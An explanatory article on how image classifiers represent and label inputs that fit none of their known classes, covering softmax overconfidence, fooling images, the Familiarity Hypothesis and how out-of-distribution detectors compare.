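# Inputs that fit no learned category: how models represent them, what models do with them, and how to detect them

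## What it means for an input to fit no category

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs such as photographs, sounds or sentences into categories. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and usually the labels in those examples are its only possible outputs. A model limited in this way is called a closed-set classifier. It must give every input one label from a fixed list, and the categories on that list are its known classes. This causes no problems as long as every input belongs to a known class, but people can send anything to a system in public use. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of users who upload selfies to a food classifier.

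A model whose only possible outputs are "cat" and "dog" has no correct label for a photograph of an aeroplane. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model may still output one of these labels with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs. This raises the questions of what numbers the model computes internally for the aeroplane, which label it outputs, and whether anyone can tell from the label or those numbers that neither answer was right.

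### From photograph to label

A neural network labels a photograph in two stages. First, a long chain of layers, the encoder E, turns the image x into a list of numbers, z = E(x), called the feature vector. The final layer then uses this vector to label the image. One network presented in the lecture *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) has feature vectors of 384 numbers. Each number measures how strongly a learned pattern is present in the image, but only roughly, because a single feature can respond to a complicated combination of patterns (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022, *The Familiarity Hypothesis*).

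The labelling layer then stores one list of weights, w_k, for each known class k. It multiplies every feature by the matching weight and adds up the products. The sum is the logit, the raw score of that class:

logit_k = w_k · z

A feature with a positive weight counts as evidence for the class, and one with a negative weight counts against it. (Many networks also add a constant for each class, which the formula leaves out.) The last step is softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

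p_k = exp(logit_k) / Σ_j exp(logit_j)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the known classes, and the label is the class with the largest p_k.

A toy classifier with two features can label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence. Feature 1 responds to sharp triangles, because these help to identify a cat's ears, and feature 2 responds to long muzzles. The weights are (2, −1) for "cat" and (−1, 2) for "dog". The aeroplane's wings and tail fin produce the feature vector (1.5, 0.2), so the logits are 2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 2.8 for "cat" and −1.5 + 2 × 0.2 = −1.1 for "dog". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 98% and 2%.

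No step in that calculation measures whether the picture looks like an animal. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so adding 5 to both leaves them unchanged. The probabilities must also sum to one over the list, so softmax cannot return "none of the known classes", as Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) put it in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. Even a picture that activated no features, with the vector (0, 0), would get 50% for each animal, and the program would still have to print one of them.

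Geometrically, the toy model's two logits are equal along the line where feature 1 equals feature 2. The model labels every point on one side of that line "cat" and every point on the other side "dog", however far the point lies from any training example. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) describes this as over-occupied space, meaning that a closed-set classifier divides the whole feature space among its known classes, so an unfamiliar input must fall in a region assigned to one of them.

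### Four kinds of difficult input

The aeroplane is easy to confuse with inputs that trouble the same model for quite different reasons.

A photograph of a cat and a dog on one sofa is ambiguous to a model that has a category for each animal, because both categories are correct and the model must choose one. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, has many such pictures. Li and colleagues picked out those to which human annotators had given several labels, and found that image classifiers were markedly less certain about them than about the rest of the collection. When they used the models' uncertainty to separate these pictures from pictures of entirely new classes, the AUROC was only around 0.6. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random known input as more familiar than a random unknown one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Low confidence is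 therefore poor evidence that an input fits no category, since the input may instead fit several.

A cartoon dog is a known class in unusual form. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a dog wearing a raincoat against a dark background, when the training photographs showed dogs on grass. In both cases the label list includes the correct answer, "dog", and a model that outputs "cat" has failed to generalise.

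Sometimes the builders of a system expect inputs that fit none of its classes and prepare for them. They might collect photographs of sofas and cars, label them "neither", and train the model to reject them. Such training examples are called known unknowns. Dhamija and colleagues define Y as the infinite set of all possible classes, C as the known classes, and U = Y \ C as everything the model should reject. Builders can collect examples from only a small part of U, called B for "background". The rest, A = U \ B, is still infinite.

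The classes in A are the unknown classes, which occur in use but had no examples in training. They are often called "unknown unknowns" to distinguish them from B. If a cat–dog model has no aeroplanes among its known unknowns, an aeroplane belongs to an unknown class. So does the fox in another example from Tamang and colleagues, which is harder to detect because it looks a lot like a dog. Researchers distinguish near cases, such as the fox, from far ones. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) adds another group: classes that had no training examples but about which the model has other information, such as a list of attributes.

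Training a network on many known unknowns may not teach it to recognize unknown classes. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards, porcupines, and a third class, "else", for everything other than these, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the "else" class, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. It had learned something about cups and skyscrapers but little about what makes something neither a keyboard nor a porcupine.

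### Semantic and covariate shift

Statisticians distinguish the cartoon dog from the aeroplane by what has shifted between training and use. P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y|x) is the distribution of labels given an input. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same, as when cartoons replace photographs but a dog is still labelled "dog". In semantic shift, new classes appear, such as the aeroplane.

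The definitions agree on covariate shift but differ on semantic shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines semantic shift as test data whose classes do not overlap with the training classes, so that each test class had probability zero in training. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define it as a change in P(y|x) with P(x) held fixed. Taken literally, this last definition excludes the aeroplane, because a source of cat and dog photographs practically never yields one, so P(x) also changes when aeroplanes appear. Yang and colleagues likewise note that a shift in the labels brings a shift in the inputs. The definition by disjoint labels is the one that matches what people mean by semantic shift.

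Wang and colleagues also offer a framing that works better than their formula. It separates the attributes that determine an image's category from those that can vary without changing it. A semantic shift changes the first group and a covariate shift changes the second, so the two shifts are separate axes. Their example is a driving system that has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle by day is a semantic shift. A car at night is a covariate shift, because its category is familiar but the conditions are not, and the system will probably perform worse. A bicycle at night is both a semantic and a covariate shift.

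The label list determines which attributes decide the category and what kind of shift an input represents, so neither can be determined from the input alone. A photograph of a husky belongs to a known class for a classifier that separates cats from dogs, but to an unknown class for a breed classifier whose only labels are beagle and poodle.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists three for a system that keeps learning while in use: clean up the input, discard it, or retrain. Cleaning up can help a model recognise a dog in a noisy photograph, but it can't help with a photograph of an aeroplane if the model has no category for aeroplanes.

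### Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection

Two research fields aim to detect inputs of this kind. In open-set recognition, a model must correctly name inputs from known classes and reject inputs from unknown ones. In out-of-distribution detection, a model must flag inputs that come from a different source than the training data, whether or not their class is new. Yang and colleagues date the second name to 2017. The two fields have developed largely separately.

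Research on open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection differs most visibly in how methods are tested. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class. For example, they might train on six of the ten digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals, and treat the other four as unknown. Out-of-distribution researchers treat one whole dataset as familiar and other datasets as foreign. For example, they might use CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, as the familiar dataset and photographs of house numbers as the foreign one. They also train freely on known unknowns. Strict versions of open-set recognition discourage this, although Dhamija and colleagues do it and still call their task open-set.

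Researchers disagree about whether open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection study the same problem. Yang and colleagues think they do for ordinary classification, because most work in both fields aims to detect new classes. Wang and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody has specified which shift the out-of-distribution benchmarks capture. When a test compares ImageNet with a dataset of places, for example, both the classes and the style of picture change. Wang and colleagues propose that open-set recognition cover semantic shift and out-of-distribution detection cover covariate shift.

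| Input to the cat–dog classifier | Open-set recognition | Out-of-distribution detection |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog in one photograph | Accepts it and picks a label | Accepts it |
| Cartoon dog | Accepts it as "dog" | Most work accepts it; some work flags it |
| Sofa, with sofas marked "neither" in training | Rejects it, though the strict task discourages such training | Flags it |
| Aeroplane, with none in training | Rejects it | Flags it |

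Flagging the ambiguous photograph is the goal of classification with a reject option, not of either field. In this older technique, the model gives no answer when its confidence is low. Geng and colleagues warn against confusing it with open-set recognition, because it still assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes.

The difference in testing matters most to someone judging a detector. Dietterich considers tests with two datasets easier, because separate collections differ in overall image statistics as well as in subject, and a detector can do well by picking up the statistical differences. He adds that these tests rarely correspond to real use, since a postal service that reads handwritten digits is unlikely to start receiving pictures of clothing. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would handle the fox.

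### When the list itself is short of a category

If someone uploads an aeroplane to a pet app by mistake, the system only needs to reject the file. Rejection alone is not enough when the same kind of unfamiliar input keeps appearing. An ontological gap is a kind of thing that occurs where people use a system but for which the system has no category.

Dietterich's own example is a project to judge the health of streams by counting the insects in them. The classifier covered 54 classes that mattered to the US Environmental Protection Agency and identified them correctly about 90% of the time. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and the nets also bring up small stones, leaves and trash. In 2011 the project estimated an equal error rate of 20% for separating new classes from the 54. This means that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the system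 would reject 20% of the insects from known classes and accept 20% of those from new classes. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was unusable until somebody solved this problem.

Geng and colleagues give a formula for how open a task is, which puts the insects in proportion:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (training classes + test classes))

An openness of zero means that training covered every class. The test on handwritten digits, with six classes in training and ten in use, has an openness of 0.13. If each of the 54 insect classes counts as one species and all 1,200 species can turn up, the stream survey has an openness of about 0.71. Including stones would raise that figure.

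Some categories are missing from the start, like the insects, while others emerge later. Dietterich and Guyer mention hoverboards, electric unicycles and roller skis, which a classifier of road vehicles could not have learned before people began to ride them, and biologists describe new species every year. Not every input that fits no category needs a new one. A stream survey may need names for some of the missing insects, but it can reject leaves every time. A detector that examines one input at a time cannot make this distinction, since it would rate the first electric unicycle and a stray aeroplane as equally unusual. Somebody has to notice that the rejected inputs resemble one another. Open-world recognition builds on that step by labelling the rejected inputs and learning them as new classes.

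Database designers have faced the same problem with class-based records. A user must choose a predefined class before creating a record, so a thing that fits none of the classes has no place in the database. *An Information Model Based on Classification Theory* and Lukyanenko's *Representing instances* both propose starting from the individual thing instead of from fixed classes.

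## Predicting what a classifier will answer when no answer is right

A closed-set classifier always answers because its known classes divide the whole feature space among them, as a single line did for the cat–dog model. With more classes, if the network adds no constants to its logits, the region of class k is the set of points z where w_k · z is at least as large as w_j · z for every other class j. These regions are wedges that extend from the origin without limit.

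Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020), in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*, call it unwise to divide up all of space on the basis of a finite number of examples and classes. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues give a formula for the resulting exposure, called open space risk:

R_O = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here O is the space far from the training examples, and S is O plus the space around those examples. The function f equals 1 where the model assigns the input to a known class and 0 where it rejects it. For a closed-set classifier, f is 1 everywhere, so the risk is the fraction of S that lies in O. A model that rejected everything in O would have a risk of zero.

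### What softmax leaves out

Suppose a model with three classes gives an image the logits (2, 0.5, 0). Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 10.04, so the probabilities are about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. A second image gets the logits (12, 10.5, 10). Each logit is 10 higher, so each exponential is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times larger. This factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula, so the probabilities are the same for both images.

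The second image matched all three classes far more strongly than the first image did, but the probabilities don't reflect this difference. The 74% measures only how much better the first class fits than the other two. It is a sensible estimate of the chance that the classifier is right only if one of the three classes must be correct.

Multiplying the logits, unlike adding to them, does change the probabilities:

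| Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.05, 0) | 0.37, 0.32, 0.31 |
| (2, 0.5, 0) | 0.74, 0.16, 0.10 |
| (20, 5, 0) | above 0.999999 for the first class |

The label is the same in every row, but the confidence ranges from near chance to near certainty. Predicting how confident a model will be about an unfamiliar input therefore requires knowing whether the input increases or decreases the differences between logits. Theory and experiment indicate that some unfamiliar inputs increase them and others decrease them.

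### Inputs scaled up without limit

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) provides the case for stretching. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and many image networks apply it after each layer. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the network is a linear formula plus constants, f(x) = Vx + a, with one row of V for each class.

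Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx travels outwards in a straight line. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the line cannot leave a region and later come back to it. Eventually it enters a last region and stays there. From then on the difference between the logits of classes k and j is

α (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

where v_k is the row of V for class k. The constants stay fixed while the first term grows in proportion to α. One class pulls ahead of all the others, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

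The theorem requires a piecewise linear network, which includes ReLU and leaky ReLU networks with the usual convolutions, skip connections and pooling, but excludes the attention layers of a transformer. No region's V may contain two identical rows, which a normally trained network should satisfy. The result holds for almost every direction x. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded.

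Hein and colleagues note that the last condition keeps the theorem from applying directly to images, and they tested how much that matters. They scaled up random noise and searched for the smallest α at which a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled-up inputs were no longer valid images. But when the researchers forced the pixel values back into the valid range, each of the four ordinary networks they tried still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the results, so valid images can cause the problem too.

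This depends on the model's design. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored training points, does the opposite, giving the classes nearly equal probabilities when an input is far from all of those points.

### Natural inputs and the drift towards a constant

The same ReLU networks appear less overconfident on ordinary photographs. The CIFAR-10 network had an average top probability of 0.95 on test images of its own classes. The average was 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, and 0.74 on photographs of classrooms. Both are still far above the 0.10 of an even guess among ten classes. Confidence also depends on how closely the inputs resemble the training images. The digit network averaged 0.82 on handwritten letters but only 0.49 on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

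*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the fall. It compares the outputs of trained networks with the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction that would do best on the training data if the network could not see its input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. Across eight image and text datasets, the outputs came closer to this constant as the test data got further from the training data.

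Kang and colleagues found that the weights of a trained layer respond mainly to a few directions in its input, the ones that training examples use. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions, so their signal weakens as it passes through the later layers, leaving the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues computed the output from these constants alone, it closely matched the class frequencies.

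This is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks because the two results vary different things. In a ReLU network with no added constants, doubling an input doubles every logit, so the size of the logits depends on the input's scale as well as on how well its pattern lines up with the weights. Kang and colleagues changed the pattern and kept the scale roughly normal; their theoretical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1. Hein and colleagues fixed the pattern and increased the scale without limit, which eventually makes even small logits very large.

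Outputs tend to drift toward the constant, but there are known exceptions. When Kang and colleagues used an adversarial method to adjust the pixels in images of digits to cause errors, the features grew and the outputs moved away from the constant. Speckled noise had the same effect on a network that estimates age from faces. The researchers suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

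The study is also limited as evidence about missing categories, because most of its shifts kept the classes and changed their appearance, as when sketches replaced photographs. The lower confidence on CIFAR-100 and the classrooms fits the same account, but it is weaker evidence because nobody measured the drift there.

A classifier that reports a cautious probability still names a class. If 70% of the training photographs were cats, a network whose output had drifted all the way to the training frequencies would label every strange image "cat" with 70% confidence. Kang and colleagues got a network to abstain by training it to predict rewards: +1 for naming the correct class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the input is ignored, naming any given class earns −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best constant choice. As they added noise to the images, this network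 abstained more and more often, while a standard classifier, trained without the option to abstain, kept naming classes.

### Images made to fool a model

Averages describe images chosen without regard to the model, but a search guided by the model's outputs can find images that fool it much more badly. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed this early on. The program stored the highest-scoring image so far for each class, altered one at random, and let the altered copy replace the stored image for any class in which it scored higher. With a digit classifier, this soon produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

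AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, was harder to fool. Images with regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% across its thousand classes, while images evolved pixel by pixel, which looked like static, reached only 22%. The patterned images often contained part of the object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not all the features of a real example. Dog and cat breeds were the hardest classes to imitate, possibly because softmax gives a breed high probability only if its score is well above those of the many similar breeds.

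In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated these tests on AlexNet and two later networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They also devised a simpler attack that starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and keeps the change only if the target class becomes more probable. After 50,000 attempts per class, at most 4% of the image had typically changed.

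| Median confidence in the target class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, search as in the original study | 91% | 52% | 79% |
| Static, search as in the original study | 26% | 29% | 95% |
| Static, longer search | 99.9% | 80% | 99.5% |
| Black image with a few changed pixels | 97% | 98% | 99.6% |

The longer search shows that the low figure for static on AlexNet came from stopping the search too soon. Despite its newer design, the transformer was the easiest of the three networks to fool with static or scattered pixels. Gupta and colleagues also retrained each network with fooling images as an extra class. Their attack still reached at least 97% median confidence, although they allowed it three times as many attempts. They retrained only the final layer, so this result is weak evidence of what retraining a whole network would do.

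This failure also occurs in models without a fixed label list. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) attacked two recent image encoders, OpenCLIP and DINOv3, which turn a picture into a vector for comparison with other vectors. They edited a white image to move its vector towards a chosen ImageNet class. The edits changed under 1% of the image's colour values on average, yet the nearly blank image matched its target better than any of the other 999 classes in 94% of cases for OpenCLIP and 86% for DINOv3. For OpenCLIP, the edited images had an average similarity to the class description of 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class. This similarity measures how well an image fits one class regardless of the others, so softmax didn't cause the high scores, and recovering the information it discards would not have exposed these images.

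In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) took photographs that a network labelled correctly and degraded them heavily while keeping the network's label the same. The network's confidence stayed at about 100% even when the CIFAR-10 pictures had become coloured noise. A second network, trained separately, recognised only 49% of the most degraded pictures.

All of these images are tailored to one model. When Borji passed degraded ImageNet pictures from one network to another, the second network assigned the same label about 10% of the time, and less often as the damage increased. In the *SPOOK* tests, random dots chosen without a search did not fool the model. Fooling images therefore matter most where someone has a reason to search for them. They prove that a model can be highly confident about an image with no recognisable content, but they don't help much in predicting what it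 will do with the next unfamiliar photograph.

### Finding the classes that absorb the missing ones

For ordinary unfamiliar inputs, the label is partly predictable. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) describes the class that an ImageNet network gives to an unknown object as arbitrary, but arbitrary labels can still be unevenly spread across classes. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 network given handwritten digits hardly ever predicted one particular class out of its ten, and predicted another with an average confidence of 0.62.

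One reason a classifier gives a particular wrong answer is that the input resembles that class. In *Beyond Retraining*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP, a model that matches images to written class names, a list that included "computer" but not "keyboard". CLIP labeled nearly all the keyboards "computer". By their measure, about half of the unknown classes in their benchmarks each tended to be assigned to one particular known class, and two similar models gave comparable results.

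Class frequency also affects which label a classifier gives, as we would expect from the drift towards a constant. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) examined networks trained on many examples of some classes and few of others. When a detector missed an unfamiliar image, the label the network gave it depended on how common each class had been in training. The probabilities were spread almost evenly across classes for the images the detector caught.

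Absorption can also get worse when teams adapt a model to new images by training it on its own labels for them. Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* that if the list of names is incomplete, the model gives images of the omitted classes names that are on the list, and training then reinforces the mistake. The model may keep making it even after someone adds the missing names. They measure this with omitted-group recall, the share of images from omitted classes that the model assigns to any omitted class once all the names are available.

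A short test reveals which classes do the absorbing in a particular model:

1. Choose classes that the model lacks, some close to its known classes and some remote. Use images from the same cameras or users as its normal inputs, and remove any that also show a known class.
2. Run the images through the model. Save each label, its probability and the full set of logits, since nobody can recover the logits from the probabilities afterwards.
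3. Make a table with a row for each missing class, showing how often the model gave each known label and how confident it was. Add the training share of each known class for comparison.
4. If the system acts automatically above some level of confidence, count how many images in each row exceed it.

Here are invented results for a cat–dog model whose training photographs were two-thirds cats:

| Missing class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Median confidence |
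|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 6% | 94% | 0.97 |
| Rabbit | 58% | 42% | 0.88 |
| Sofa | 95% | 5% | 0.69 |

The classifier labels the foxes "dog", with confidence too similar to its confidence on real dogs for any cut-off to separate the two. It labels nearly all the sofas "cat", with confidence close to the share of cats in the training data, which suggests that it is falling back on its default. It divides the rabbits between the two labels but is still fairly sure about each one, so the individual photographs probably contain cues, such as ears or fur, that favour one label or the other. Someone looking for missing categories in this system should start with the images labelled "dog", including those labelled with the highest confidence.

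## Finding where unfamiliar inputs land inside the model

The label a classifier gives an aeroplane depends on where the aeroplane's feature vector lies among those of the known classes. If the classifier is a network that has not learned to recognise aeroplanes, the vector may not lie far from those classes, because the network learns features that help to separate the classes it knows. Features chosen by people can also describe unfamiliar inputs, and can set them apart. For example, a classic dataset of iris flowers lists petal and sepal lengths, which can be measured on any iris, for three species. Setosa would be an obvious outlier to a model trained only on the other two, versicolor and virginica, because setosa petals are much shorter.

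In several networks, images of unknown classes lay closer to the centre of the feature space than images of known classes. Dietterich and Guyer trained a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and drew a two-dimensional map of the feature vectors for all ten. The six known classes formed separate clusters, and the other four mostly fell in the middle. Such maps can distort distances, so feature magnitude, the length ‖z‖ of the feature vector, is better evidence. Vaze and colleagues found much smaller magnitudes for unknown classes in another network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Tack and colleagues found the same in a network trained without class labels.

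### The Familiarity Hypothesis

Vaze and colleagues also found that a well-trained classifier's largest logit separates known from unknown classes about as well as more elaborate methods do. Dietterich and Guyer's Familiarity Hypothesis is that this works mainly because unfamiliar images lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them.

The logit for class k is logit_k = w_k · z, so each feature z_j adds w_kj z_j to that class's score. Suppose every feature is positive when its pattern is present in the image and zero when it is absent. A photograph of a known class activates many features that have positive weights for that class. A novel object has fewer patterns that matter to any known class, so it activates fewer of these features. Every class's sum then has fewer positive terms, and the largest logit is lower than it would be for a known class.

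In the toy cat–dog model, an ordinary cat might have the feature vector (3, 0.3), which gives a "cat" logit of 5.7. The aeroplane's vector is (1.5, 0.2), which gives a logit of only 2.8. Softmax nearly hides this difference, since it gives "cat" a probability of at least 98% in both cases. The aeroplane's logit is lower only because the feature that indicates a cat responds less strongly to it. Its engines and cabin windows don't affect the logit, because neither feature responds to them.

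The logit for class k also equals ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k, where θ_k is the angle between the feature vector z and the class's weight vector w_k. The largest logit can therefore be low because the feature vector has a small magnitude, because it points away from every class's weight vector, or for both reasons.

To find out what made the vectors shorter, Dietterich and Guyer counted strongly active features in their CIFAR-10 network. Images of known classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, and images of novel classes had about 6. The novel images had fewer at every threshold except the very lowest. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the missing features might describe the background rather than the object.

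### Blurring the object

Dietterich and Guyer's next experiment separated object from background. They used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the outline of each object. They kept images with a single object, added about 295,000 matching ImageNet photographs for training, and split 15 classes into eight known classes, including aeroplanes and dogs, and seven novel classes, including cats and sofas. Then they replaced the object in each photograph with a heavily blurred copy and left the background sharp. A feature whose activation changed must depend at least partly on the object. A feature whose activation stayed the same might still depend on the object, because the blur kept the object's outline and the feature might respond only to that.

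For each class, they called a feature a presence feature if blurring lowered its average activation and an absence feature if blurring raised it. The sign of the feature's weight then determines what blurring does to the logit:

| Feature type | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Falls |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Falls |
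| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Rises |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Rises |

For the class "cat", a feature that responds to pointed ears would be a positive presence feature. One that responds to smooth, blank surfaces might be a negative absence feature, because its activity is low when a cat is visible and counts against "cat".

If the hypothesis is right, a novel object should affect the logit much as blurring does, mainly through the positive presence and negative absence features. Dietterich and Guyer checked this on image 838, which had the smallest maximum logit of the 857 novel images. For each feature, they took the average contribution w_kj z_j on known images of the predicted class and subtracted the contribution on image 838. Positive presence features lowered the logit by 6.232 in total, negative absence features by 1.114, positive absence features by 0.050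 and negative presence features by 0.130. Missing positive presence features account for 83% of the drop.

The 1.114 is harder to interpret. A feature with a negative weight may be active because the familiar object is missing or because the new object happens to trigger it, and the sum does not separate the two. Image 838 is also an extreme case, so the pattern over all 857 images matters more. Across those images, positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score. In the novel images with the highest logits, these features were more active than their average in real members of the predicted class. A detector based on the largest logit will miss these images, which probably include the fox mistaken for a dog.

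### Three predictions

The hypothesis implies that a detector should do better if it considers only the features relevant to each class. Dietterich and Guyer therefore predicted that the largest logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average, relative to how much the features normally vary. The distance gives a feature the same importance for every class, whether or not that class depends on it. They compared the two, along with the largest softmax probability, on five splits into known and novel classes. The figures are AUROCs:

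| Known and novel classes | Largest logit | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 and 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette, 6 and 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 and 1,000 (easy) | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 and 1,000 (hard) | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would make it look novel. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the blurred PASCAL photographs. With sharp images, the largest logit separated known from novel objects with an AUROC of 0.671. When they blurred the known objects and left the novel ones sharp, the AUROC fell to 0.540, so the logit barely separated the two groups. A system that rejects inputs whose largest logit is low will also reject known objects that are out of focus or half hidden.

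Finally, they predicted that training on extra classes would help because the network would learn more informative features. They chose ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100, then trained one network on only the known classes and another on those plus the remaining 80. Although they ignored the 80 extra logits when scoring images, the AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886. Many features also became more specialised. In the network trained on only the known classes, most features were active on 30–50% of known images, and none on fewer than 20%. With the extra classes, these percentages varied more widely, and five of the 384 features were active on at most 2% of images.

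This seems to conflict with the keyboard and porcupine experiment, in which training on cups and skyscrapers taught a network little about other unknown classes. But the extra objects in that experiment all shared the label "else", whereas here there were many more classes, 80, and each kept its own label, so the network needed features that distinguished them. The gain is good evidence that training on extra labelled classes helps, but weaker evidence for the hypothesis, since richer features might help a detector regardless of how it works. The novel images still activated fewer features than the known ones, and the Mahalanobis distance still reached only 0.588.

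Later evidence for the hypothesis is weaker. In *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024), images from other datasets were easier to distinguish from CIFAR-10 images when cropped than when resized, supposedly because cropping breaks up familiar overall shapes. But cropping and resizing also change an image's scale and texture, so familiarity is not the only possible explanation.

### How a familiar object hides an unfamiliar one

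A photograph of a sofa might give the toy model the feature vector (0.2, 0.1) and a largest logit of 0.3, low enough for the detector to reject it. If there is a cat on the sofa, its ears activate feature 1 as strongly as before, the largest logit returns to about 5.7, and the detector accepts the photograph. The sofa can't lower the score because the network has no feature that would treat it as evidence against "cat".

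Dietterich and Guyer derived this failure from the hypothesis but did not test it separately. It matters when known and unknown things appear together, such as a familiar insect and a new one in the same photograph of a stream sample. They propose locating the objects first and scoring each one on its own. They also expect attackers to exploit the weakness by adding familiar features to the background of an image of something new.

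An object with only one new part can cause the same problem. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors that rely on familiar features consistently miss anomalies caused by features the encoder represents poorly. Its method treats whatever the familiar features leave unexplained as evidence of novelty, and it missed fewer anomalies.

Dietterich and Guyer compare such networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment. The kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines and were afterwards almost blind to lines in the other direction.

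### Larger networks break part of the pattern

Dietterich and Guyer obtained these results, published in 2022, from convolutional networks that were already several years old. Their finding about feature magnitude does not hold for image models in general. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that, in publicly available ImageNet models, natural photographs of unknown classes often had larger feature magnitudes than photographs of known ones. Random noise and single-colour images tended to have small magnitudes.

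Pretraining on a bigger dataset doesn't explain the change, since Müller and Hein saw it in models with and without pretraining. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) still found the old pattern of smaller magnitudes for unknown classes in networks trained from scratch on parts of ImageNet. They also found that some training methods that use known unknowns shrink the features of similar known classes, a failure they call magnitude collapse. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, conclude that there is no consistent pattern in either direction, partly because magnitudes differ so much among the known classes. Anyone who wants to use magnitude to detect missing categories therefore has to measure it in their own model.

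Evidence also counts against the first prediction. Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 models, setting each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measuring the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. Averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images, this share was 49.0% for the largest logit and 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance, the reverse of the 2022 ranking. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 before measuring the distance lowered the share to 34.9%.

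But the reversal depends on the test. On the two collections most similar to ImageNet, the largest logit and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance were almost level, at 62.0% and 62.5% (lower is better), and only the rescaled distance was clearly better, at 52.9%. One of the two collections, SSB-hard, comes from the same researchers as the hard ImageNet split in the 2022 study. On SSB-hard, the largest logit beat the ordinary distance for all three models whose results Müller and Hein give separately.

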